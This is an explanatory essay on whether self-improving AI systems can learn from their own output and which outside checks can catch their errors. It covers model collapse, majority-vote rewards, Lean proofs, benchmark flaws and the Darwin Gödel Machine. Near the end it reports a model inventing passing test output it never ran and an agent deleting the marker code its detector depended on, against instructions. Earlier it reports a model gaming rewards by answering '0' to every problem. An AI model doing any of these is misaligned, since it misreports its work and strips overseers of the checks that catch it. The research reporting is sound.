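The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent machines could do without a central model. A History of AI quotes his slogan, "The world is its own best model." A robot that constantly checks its surroundings doesn't need a stored map, which could be incomplete or out of date. If someone moves a chair, the robot can sense the chair's new position.

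*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots that operated without supervision in ordinary offices. They were built from many simple processes running in parallel, each of which connected perception directly to action and communicated little with the others.

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a reply to Brooks, but the two positions conflict less than they appear to. The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain certain information, not that the agent stores it in one place or uses it to plan. A machine built from Brooks's parallel processes could therefore satisfy the theorem if those processes together produced the right choices. The theorem is also consistent with agents succeeding at narrow or short-term tasks without an accurate model.

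Brooks's approach has an advantage when conditions change, since the 2025 theorem assumes transition probabilities stay fixed. But current observations are not always enough. At the fork, the agent could see exactly where it was but also had to remember what its controls had done. The full claim that intelligent behaviour needs no internal information about the world is therefore hard to defend for an agent that must achieve many long-term goals.

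### Success by the agent's own standard

In their 2025 theorem, Richens and colleagues infer the accuracy of an agent's model from the agent's success in the environment. They also consider an agent whose choices are nearly ideal according to its own model. In that case, the same procedure recovers the agent's model, whether or not it is accurate.

Suppose the crack program believes that 6% of parts crack at 900 °C, when the true rate is 20%. Given the two buttons, it switches from red to green at $k = 3$, which gives an estimate of 6%. According to its own model, green is then the best choice, with a 65% chance of success, so its failure rate on this goal is zero by its own standard. In the factory, green would succeed only 0.6% of the time, because at most three of the 50 parts can crack, while red would succeed 99.4% of the time.

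Checking only whether the program's choices fit its beliefs would not reveal the error, but counting the cracked parts would. Success at 900 °C would still show nothing about the program's model at 950 °C unless the program also had to achieve goals at that temperature. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, so it doesn't establish what the program must know about something it cannot detect, such as hydrogen in the metal.

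The theorem applies to one set of choices at a time. If the program rewrites itself, the new version has to succeed in the factory too, because the old version's results don't show that the new version's model is accurate.

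## What happens when a system learns from its own output?

A system that learns only from its own output gains no new information about the world, but it can get better at using the information it has. Training it to copy its output exactly leaves it unchanged, and repeatedly training it on small samples of that output destroys what it knew. Rewarding language models for giving consistent answers has produced large gains in mathematics, but one model trained this way answered "0" to unrelated science problems.

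### The argument that a closed system cannot improve

The argument rests on the data-processing inequality. Let $M$ be an unknown fact about the world, $D$ the system's data, $B$ its background knowledge and $Y$ anything it computes from them. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. As Zenil and colleagues state the inequality,

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;\,D,B)$$

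This holds as long as any random numbers the system uses have no connection to $M$. If the crack program's records contain no trace of the acid bath, a successor trained on artificial records generated from them will miss it too. A comment on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* gives a simpler case. If someone flips a coin and hides it, a system cannot learn the result by building a more intelligent successor.

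Another version of the argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A closed system with no source of true randomness cannot increase its own Kolmogorov complexity. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* imagines a program that simulates the evolution of $10^{44}$ organisms and prints the winner. The winner may look intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's. Some critics conclude from this limit that a closed AI could not become more intelligent.

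That conclusion wrongly assumes that greater intelligence requires greater complexity. A few million random changes to the winning organism would raise its complexity enormously without making it any fitter. A better program can also be simpler. Another comment on the LessWrong post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them, while the other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity.

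### What a closed system can still gain

The data-processing inequality is harder to dismiss, but it limits only how much information the data contain, and a finite system may have used very little of that information. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work. The rules of Go likewise determine how good every move is, but a beginner who knows the rules still plays badly.

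The comment about the coin makes this point with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The source code for a version that plays one practice game differs from the code for a version that plays $10^{20}$ only in the few characters that set the number of games, so the two have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. But someone who wants a good opponent now would choose the version that has finished its $10^{20}$ games.

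Zenil and colleagues calculate the gain in a simple case. Suppose the factory has complete records of $n$ parts, exactly one of which has a defect, and every part is equally likely to be the one. A program with time to read only $b$ records learns, on average,

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b) \text{ bits}$$

about which part it is. With 1,024 records, reading half of them yields 5.5 bits and reading all of them yields 10. Extra computing time brings the program closer to the 10-bit limit but cannot raise the limit.

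The strength of the argument therefore depends on the subject. In mathematics and board games, the axioms or rules determine the answers to a vast number of open questions, so a closed system could improve for a very long time. *Complexity and Intelligence* suggests that a 400-bit program with unlimited computing power could simulate a universe whose inhabitants become superb mathematicians. But no axioms determine the true cracking rate of a batch of parts, so a program needs measurements to find it.

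### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that some AI researchers called unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", because they had spent decades building learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled. The best-known of these programs, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but they also "ran out of steam".

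Hall also describes a theoretical argument for the same view. A learner needs built-in assumptions to learn quickly, but stronger assumptions restrict what it can learn and make it more likely to get stuck. Any learner fast enough to be useful must therefore be limited.

Hall replies that the scientific community has no apparent limit. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but a community can try many assumptions and eventually replace the ones that fail. He concludes that unlimited improvement is possible, and that anyone who could build a human-level AI could build a community of them. He expects any takeoff to be fairly slow, because it would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

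This is a good reply to the claim that every learner must stall. But scientists keep making observations, so it doesn't show that a closed system can avoid stalling. The failures of AM and Eurisko don't settle the question either, because two programs are weak evidence about all possible ones.

### How much outside data is enough?

Suppose a system trains its successor only to reproduce its own output. If $Q$ is the distribution of the system's output and $R$ is the successor's, the successor's average loss is

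$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term is the entropy of $Q$, which the successor cannot change. The second measures how far $R$ differs from $Q$, and is zero only when the two are equal. Perfect training therefore makes $R$ an exact copy of $Q$. If the crack program forecasts that 6% of parts will crack, it will generate records in which 6% crack, and its successor will learn to forecast 6%.

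Zenil and colleagues then add some outside data. Let $P$ be the true distribution, $Q_t$ the system's distribution after $t$ rounds, and $\alpha_t$ the share of outside data in round $t$. Each round mixes the two:

$$Q_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_{t-1}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha_t$. After many rounds, the error is the original error times the product of these factors.

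Suppose the crack program starts with its forecast of 6%, 14 points below the true rate of 20%. The table compares two schedules in which the share of outside data shrinks towards zero.

| Round | Outside share $1/(t+1)$ | Remaining error | Outside share $1/(t+1)^2$ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 14 points | – | 14 points |
| 1 | 50% | 7 points | 25% | 10.5 points |
| 9 | 10% | 1.4 points | 1% | 7.7 points |
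| 99 | 1% | 0.14 points | 0.01% | 7.07 points |
| Limit | 0% | 0 points | 0% | 7 points |

The error disappears under the first schedule, but half of it remains forever under the second, because the shares add up differently. The sum $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$ grows without limit, while $1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + \dots$ never exceeds 0.645. As long as no round uses only outside data, the error disappears exactly when the sum of the shares grows without limit.

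According to Chen and colleagues, Zenil made the stronger claim that a system degenerates whenever its share of outside information falls towards zero. The first schedule is a counterexample, and Zenil and colleagues now reject that formulation as too strong.

The model assumes that the outside data are accurate. If they came from the supplier who sends only sound parts, the first schedule would bring the forecast to zero instead of 20%. The model also treats all correction as a share of the data, but a proof checker or an experiment can reject a mistake while adding almost nothing to the training set.

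### Model collapse

The mixture model also assumes that each generation learns the previous one's distribution exactly. A real system learns from a limited sample, which introduces random errors. Zenil and colleagues analyse a system that draws $N$ outcomes from its current distribution, takes their frequencies as its new distribution, and repeats. They measure diversity as the probability that two independent draws differ, $V = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. On average, each round multiplies $V$ by $1 - 1/N$.

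Suppose the crack program starts with the correct rate of 20% and generates 100 artificial records each round. Its expected diversity falls to 37% of the original after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. Eventually the records show either no cracks or only cracks, and after that they cannot change. Sampling errors average out to zero, so the average rate over many runs stays at 20%. But each run ends at a wrong rate, about four in five at 0% and one in five at 100%.

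Rare events are especially easy to lose. If a fault affects one part in a thousand, about 90% of samples of 100 parts will include no part with the fault, and a model trained on such a sample will never produce the fault.

Researchers call this degeneration *model collapse*. In a 2024 *Nature* article, Shumailov and colleagues reported that generative models trained repeatedly on their own output lost the rare cases and then degenerated. Zhang and colleagues cite work from the same year by Dohmatob and colleagues, which found that even a tiny fraction of artificial data could trigger collapse, so that enlarging the training set no longer helped.

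Other experiments showed that the result depends on what happens to the old data. According to Zenil and colleagues, keeping the original data or accumulating data across generations can prevent the degradation that occurs when each generation's output replaces the last. Suppose the program in the crack example keeps its first 100 real records and adds 100 artificial ones every round. Each new batch is a smaller part of the growing collection, so its sampling errors matter less. On average, the program keeps at least 99.4% of its original diversity, however many rounds it runs.

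Keeping the data doesn't correct errors already in it. If 25 of the first 100 real parts happened to crack, the program's estimate would stay close to 25% even though the true rate is 20%. To correct this, the program needs enough new outside data to outweigh the sampling errors. Zenil and colleagues show that an outside share of $1/(t+1)$ in round $t$ is enough if the sample grows as $(t+1)^2$. The number of real records then grows even as their share shrinks, reaching 100 out of 10,000 in round 99.

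More recent studies in Chen and colleagues' survey treat collapse as an engineering problem. One found that image-generating diffusion models can learn from their own output if developers control the build-up of hallucinations and keep the images aligned with human perception. Another traced collapse in reasoning models to unbalanced data and overthinking, and found that both can be fixed. Chen and colleagues conclude that systems degrade in fully closed loops, but that practical systems don't have to use such loops. No one has yet established how little outside information is enough to prevent collapse.

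### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model can learn from the answers it gives most often instead of imitating all of its output. *SeRL* (2025) uses a simple version of this method. The model answers a question several times, and the training program, which has no answer key, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every response that matches it. The aim is to make a single response from the trained model as accurate as a vote among many responses from the original.

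*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for one question considered alone, rewarding a model for matching its own most likely answer drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether it is right or wrong.

| Question | Correct answer before training | Most common wrong answer | Correct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 35% | 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 0% |
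| Average accuracy | 43% | | 67% |

Before training, a majority vote would have got two of the three questions (67%) right. Training raises the accuracy of a single answer from 43% to 67%, but no further.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that all rewards a model derives from its own answers or confidence work the same way, by sharpening the model's initial preferences. Sharpening helps when the model's confidence matches correctness and fails when it doesn't.

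Some results exceed the ceiling in the table. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) discusses TTRL, a method that used majority-vote rewards to train the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate, on average, than the original model's 64-answer vote. In their own experiments, Wilson and colleagues looked at problems that the model had not trained on and for which its majority answer was initially wrong. After training, the majority answer became correct about three times as often as fresh sampling alone would explain.

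### How wrong votes can help

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the way training combines the changes from many questions into one update to shared weights, so the model doesn't learn each question separately. In the models they measured, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

One analysis covered 76 training questions for which the most common answer was wrong. Training rewarded that wrong answer, but a small step in the direction of the batch's combined update would have made the correct answer more likely for 82% of the questions. Almost all of this benefit came from the other questions in the batch, which helped about as much as they would have if every label had been correct.

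This works when the errors are unrelated. Correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, so their total effect grows in proportion to the number of questions, $B$. Unrelated errors push in different directions and partly cancel, so their total effect grows only as $\sqrt{B}$. A batch four times as large has four times the useful signal but only twice the net error.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing correct labels. Randomly reversing up to 30% of them did not change the direction of the expected update. At 30%, the update was 40% as large, because each reversed label cancels a correct one. When they reversed the same fraction by a rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost its original direction. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random reversals. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected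 update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error.

These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality because the models had already learned a great deal of mathematics from human text, and the votes helped them apply it more reliably. Training with true answers still produced better results on unseen problems. Wilson and colleagues also expect the method to fail when errors are shared, as with a widespread misconception. A crack program that had no information about the acid bath would make the same kind of error for every affected part, so a larger batch would not cancel it.

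### When agreement replaces the answer

Longer training often undoes the gains. He et al. found that performance rose and then fell with every self-derived reward they tested. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched the correctness of its answers, rather than on engineering choices. Training on small, specialised sets of questions avoided collapse, even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong.

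*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on science problems with majority-vote rewards, which depend on whether the model's attempts agree and not on whether the answer is right. By training step 846, it could work out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then give its final answer as 0. On another problem, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the model's attempts agreed, which is easy to achieve by answering 0 to everything.

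Agreement can be misleading well before that point. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training a 7-billion-parameter model on majority-vote labels with training it on true answers, using problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model's agreement with itself rose much faster with majority-vote labels, but its accuracy did not rise with it. The crack program had the same problem when its three routines converged on 6%.

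*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews several safeguards. One ignores uncertain majorities, and another intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. The safeguards reduce the danger, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

Asking a model to criticise its own work has a similar limit. Chen and colleagues describe a study, Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies revised their own answers ten times without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the ten rounds, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. Adding a single verification step in the third round made the amount of new information rise again.

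An outside reward doesn't guarantee stability either. In another study Chen and colleagues describe, a model learned to write code from a reward based on whether the code worked. Its success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was accurate, so the training process must have caused the collapse.

### A model that treats its own choice as evidence

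Majority-vote training treats a model's own answer as if it came from someone who knew the truth. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how a similar mistake can make a model certain of something it has no evidence for.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, so in every record the opened box contains the prize.

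Now the model has to choose, but nobody tells it where the prize is. It predicts that the expert would open either box with probability 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{chose 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although its chance is still 1/2. It would have done the same if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The expert's choice was good evidence of where the prize was because it depended on the prize's location, but the model's choice didn't, so it provides no evidence.

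The cure is to treat the model's own action as an *intervention*, meaning something set from outside the process that produced the records. Causal theorists write this as $do(\text{choose 1})$. Since the model would have been equally likely to choose box 1 wherever the prize was, its choice cancels out of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{choose 1})) = \tfrac12$$

The model should still learn from what it finds. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". If the model opens box 1 and sees a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2.

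The delusion can arise even when the expert is imperfect. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, and the model repeatedly picks box 1 without opening it.

| Times the model has picked box 1 | Belief in box 1 if its choices count as evidence | Belief if they count as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 50% |
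| 3 | 99.9% | 50% |

The first choice also makes the model more likely to repeat itself. After picking box 1 once, it predicts an 82% probability that the expert would pick box 1 again. NARS keeps a list of the inputs behind each belief to keep beliefs from strengthening themselves in a similar way.

An agent's choice can sometimes be real evidence about its surroundings. The embedded agent that played against an exact copy of itself could use its own choice to predict the copy's, because the same program produced both. A system therefore has to know what caused the pattern in its data, and records of actions and results may not reveal this. If choosing a box caused the prize to appear there, the records would look the same, and the model's prediction of a prize there would be correct.

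The problem also disappears if the model can see where the prize is before it chooses, because its choice then adds no new information. For cases where it can't, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model with different error signals for outside observations and its own actions, so that it learns to treat the results of its past actions as evidence, but not the actions themselves.

### Is growth the same as improvement?

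In *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data*, Ando (2025) considers an AI system that adds its output to a stored context and uses that context to produce more output. He proves that the system's internal complexity, measured by the size of this context, can grow without bound. This appears to show that learning from one's own output leads to unlimited progress.

The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that once the context is larger than a threshold $\Gamma$, every new output contains more than $\Gamma$ units of information. The second is that each update enlarges the context by at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ of that information. The context therefore grows by at least $\delta\Gamma$ every round. With $\Gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.5$, it grows by at least 5 units a round and eventually exceeds any limit.

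This reasoning is valid, but the assumptions already guarantee growth, and none of them concerns accuracy. Ando suggests several measures of information, including the number of bits a compression program can save. A long text that repeats one sentence scores very well by this measure because it compresses easily.

Ando tested the idea on a version of the language model Llama-3-8B by feeding its output back to it. When the model chose each token partly at random, the context grew by about 22 tokens a round and reached 218 tokens after ten rounds. When it always chose the most likely token, the context settled at 9 tokens. Ando did not measure whether the longer text helped the model answer questions correctly. He acknowledges that the context cannot keep growing in a model with a fixed context window, which has to discard old text to make room for new.

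He also recommends adding controlled noise from outside to keep the loop from degenerating. Noise can stop a system from repeating itself, but random numbers contain no information about the world. They would add variety to the crack program's records without bringing its forecast closer to 20%.

Von Neumann meant a different kind of complexity when he discussed machines that build more complex machines. In a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, he describes it as "the potentiality to do things", which depends on how difficult a machine's purposeful operations are, not on how intricate the machine is. By that standard, the parabola program is an advance on the one that stores a hundred points, even though it is much smaller. Finding this out requires comparing both programs' predictions with the path of a real ball.

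## Which outside checks can tell a self-improving system that it is wrong?

No single check can expose every mistake. A proof checker finds invalid steps in an argument but does not test whether the argument's assumptions are true. An experiment can reveal a false assumption, but only under the conditions tested. Any check is much less useful if the system can choose which results count.

### What each check covers

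Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improving systems, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers down to a model's assessment of its own work. In their survey, systems with stronger signals also improved themselves more. In one study they describe, nine language models refined literary translations, mainly improving fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

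A reliable check is useful only if it tests the claim in question. A proof checker makes fewer mistakes than a test rig, but only the rig can show that 20% of the parts in a batch crack.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Who won this game | Weaknesses against other opponents | Computing time for many games |
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms | A badly worded conclusion or a false axiom | Writing a proof in full detail |
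| Program tests | The program gave the right output for these inputs | Errors on other inputs | Choosing inputs and correct outputs |
| Benchmark | How many of a fixed set of tasks the system solved | Broken tasks, cheating and skills the tasks leave out | Running every task, often several times |
| Physical experiment | What happened under the conditions of the test | Other conditions, and effects the instruments don't register | Materials, equipment and time |

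The rules of a game determine who won, but a win over one opponent doesn't always mean the player has improved. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by playing against its previous version, and the first version always plays rock. The second version learns to always play paper and wins every game. The third wins every game with scissors, and the fourth wins every game with rock. After three apparent improvements, the program is back where it started. Games against all the earlier versions would have revealed the problem.

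Physical experiments need many trials when failures are rare. If the factory tests 100 parts and none crack, the true cracking rate could still be 3%, since a batch with that rate would pass about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 parts. The rig must also imitate a year of use in much less time, so its results are reliable only if parts fail in the same way under faster loading.

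Simulated tests cost less but introduce the simulator's errors. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, describes experiments in which researchers broke a simulator in various ways. A few of the strongest models coped well because they first measured where the simulator was accurate and based their estimates on that. Older models did not do this.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the definitions and axioms, no matter who wrote it. An AI system can therefore try a huge number of proofs, most of them wrong, and keep one that the checker accepts.

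A recent example concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, or matrix. For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. The full formulas for both become enormous for large matrices. There is a shortcut for calculating the determinant, but the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that there is none for the permanent. This conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

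Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of it on 23 November 2026, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix requires at least about

$$e^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

additions and multiplications, for some positive constant $c$. A polynomial number of operations, $n^k$, equals $e^{k \log n}$. However large $k$ is, $c(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually exceeds $k \log n$, so no polynomial number is enough. Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a much higher standard of certainty than mathematics journals normally demand.

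Other AI proofs from the same autumn were even longer. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce the first complete machine-checked proof of that theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and people needed months to verify it. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. That proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

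A checker can certify a proof before any person understands it. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that this proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no one had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI.

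None of these proofs required new measurements of the physical world. The models had learned from human mathematics and could use the checker to test whether a new argument worked. This is strong evidence that a system can make major discoveries with little new physical data in subjects where definitions and axioms determine the answer.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The checker verifies the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from what the author meant, so a reader who wants to know what a proof establishes needs to compare the Lean and English versions. This is much less work than reading millions of lines, because the meaning of the result depends only on the final theorem and the definitions it uses. Aaronson has no patience with the people he expects to use slight differences between the two versions as an excuse to dismiss the new proofs.

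Definitions can have unexpected consequences. Lean's standard mathematics library defines any number divided by zero as zero, because every operation has to return something. Suppose the crack program defines an alloy's failure rate as the number of cracked parts divided by the number tested. For an alloy that nobody has tested, this is 0/0, so the program can prove that the failure rate is below 1%. The checker is right to accept the proof, but the definition doesn't express what the engineers wanted to know about the alloy.

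A system that writes its own theorems could pass a perfect proof checker without learning anything useful. If the system is allowed to change the definitions as well as the proofs, someone or something outside it has to check the definitions too.

Proofs about real machines also depend on assumptions about how those machines behave. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs concern compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so they still hold if the compiler made a mistake in translation. Claude also found bugs that had escaped notice for years, and in some cases patched a library before proving the property. Such work used to take years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system,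 took experts 20 person-years.

One of the proofs covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors. It shows that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could not establish this, because even a 16-byte limit would allow about $3 \times 10^{38}$ inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about $10^{22}$ years.

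But the guarantee does not cover longer inputs or programs that run several threads. A program with no memory errors could also return a wrong answer. The proof assumes the chip works as specified, so it would not have helped the Gödel machine whose chip had a wiring fault. A similar proof could show that the crack program never reads outside its memory, but not that 20% of parts crack.

### Benchmarks contain mistakes too

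Many self-improving systems rely on benchmarks because most useful changes come without a proof that they help, and a fixed set of tasks gives a quick score. One of the best known is SWE-bench, which runs tests to check whether an AI system has fixed problems in real software projects. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on it.

When systems score close to the maximum on a benchmark, errors in the benchmark can matter more than differences between the systems. Clark notes that about 6% of the labels in the standard test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, are wrong or ambiguous. If all of those labels were wrong, a program that identified every photograph correctly would score about 94%. A self-improving program could score higher only by learning to reproduce the mistakes.

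OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The programmer Simon Willison points out that OpenAI published the audit just before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6% on the benchmark, compared with a rival model's 80%. The timing is a reason to check the audit, but it doesn't show that the audit is wrong.

Independent evaluators have similar difficulties. The research group Epoch AI verified one of the benchmarks it had recently reviewed, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks but found that the result depended heavily on METR's own choices as evaluator.

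Scores vary by chance even on a benchmark without errors. If a system solves about half of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so a gain of five points may be due to chance. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 points.

### Changes on probation

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that a system should try small changes and keep those that turn out to be useful in practice. They called this *experience-based AI*. Schmidhuber had designed the proof-based Gödel machine 13 years earlier, but in this paper he and his colleagues were sceptical of relying on proofs in advance.

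The Future of Life Institute's description of the project gives false axioms and the Löbian obstacle as reasons not to rely on such proofs. Another reason is that the system would need either extraordinary foresight or an impossibly long search to find a worthwhile change that it can also prove beneficial. Steunebrink and his co-authors add that a system might improve itself perfectly towards a goal that was flawed from the start.

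Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists five properties that every self-change should have:

- *Fine-grained.* The change affects one small piece of knowledge. For example, the crack program might add a rule that parts from the coldest slot in the furnace tray are likely to crack.
- *Additive.* The program keeps its existing rules alongside the new one.
- *Tentative.* The new rule has little influence at first.
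- *Rated over time.* Its influence grows or shrinks as its forecasts succeed or fail.
- *Revertible.* The program can remove the rule if it does badly.

The system can try a change without reasoning about it first. Steunebrink calls the resulting evidence a backward-looking "proof". His example is a working system called AERA, which the 2016 paper treats as a proof of concept.

Like Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm, this approach can undo a harmful change even when the reason it failed is unknown. When accuracy drops, the cause is also easier to find among small changes than in a thousand-line rewrite. But some improvements require many pieces to change together, and a system that rates each piece separately could reject every piece.

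Removing a bad rule also doesn't undo what the system did while following it. The program can delete the rule that made it ship a batch of weak parts, but those parts will still crack. Steunebrink proposes teaching and testing the system before it becomes powerful, while its mistakes do little harm. This works only if the system's early behaviour predicts its later behaviour. When a change's failure would be irreversible, a proof may be worth the effort despite its assumptions, because a trial could do too much harm.

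### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a self-modifying coding agent that evaluates its changes to itself with tests instead of proofs. The paper argues that most useful changes to an AI system cannot be proven beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, might help one model and confuse another.

The agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can rewrite the program. The system starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of its descendants over 80 rounds. To produce a new agent:

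1. The system chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests a general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the improvement.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The strongest agents attempt up to 200 tasks in the SWE-bench runs.

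The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is its benchmark score and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent with a score of 50% and no children has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for a childless agent that scores 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05. The system therefore returns to weaker agents from time to time, which helps when a change lowers the score at first but makes a later improvement possible.

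The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full version of Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The agent's useful changes included a tool for replacing a specific piece of text instead of rewriting an entire file, and a routine that tried a task several times and picked the best attempt.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with a part missing, using a subset of Polyglot.

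| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the control run (third row), the starting agent wrote every change and the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so letting improved agents make the changes added 11 of the full run's 30 points. The 11-point figure is uncertain, because the full run cost about \$22,000 and the control about \$10,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its results there were fairly stable.

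The archive made a larger difference. Without it, one bad change could weaken the agent that had to make all the later ones.

Some gains carried over to new conditions. The agent that the system developed for SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. Running on a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the starting agent. But the agent developed for Polyglot scored only about one point higher than the starting agent when both ran on Claude models. Some changes may have been useful mainly for the model that the system used during development.

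This kind of transfer matters because o1's instructions included the benchmark's private tests, so an agent could have raised its score by storing the answers. The researchers found no sign of this in the records or code changes, and stored answers would not have helped on the other benchmark.

### An invented test record

During long tasks, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had not used. In one case it produced a record of six software tests, all passing in 0.001 seconds, and explained what each test had verified, although it had not run any of them. An agent that relied on this text would have mistaken the model's own output for an outside check.

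Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop the model from imitating tools instead of using them. The program inserted special markers into its record whenever the model really used a tool, so if the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating one. Agents earned up to 2 points for using real tools and avoiding imitations.

One agent scored 1.67, partly by detecting and removing invented tool output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it had removed the code that inserted the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool output, but the detector could no longer catch it.

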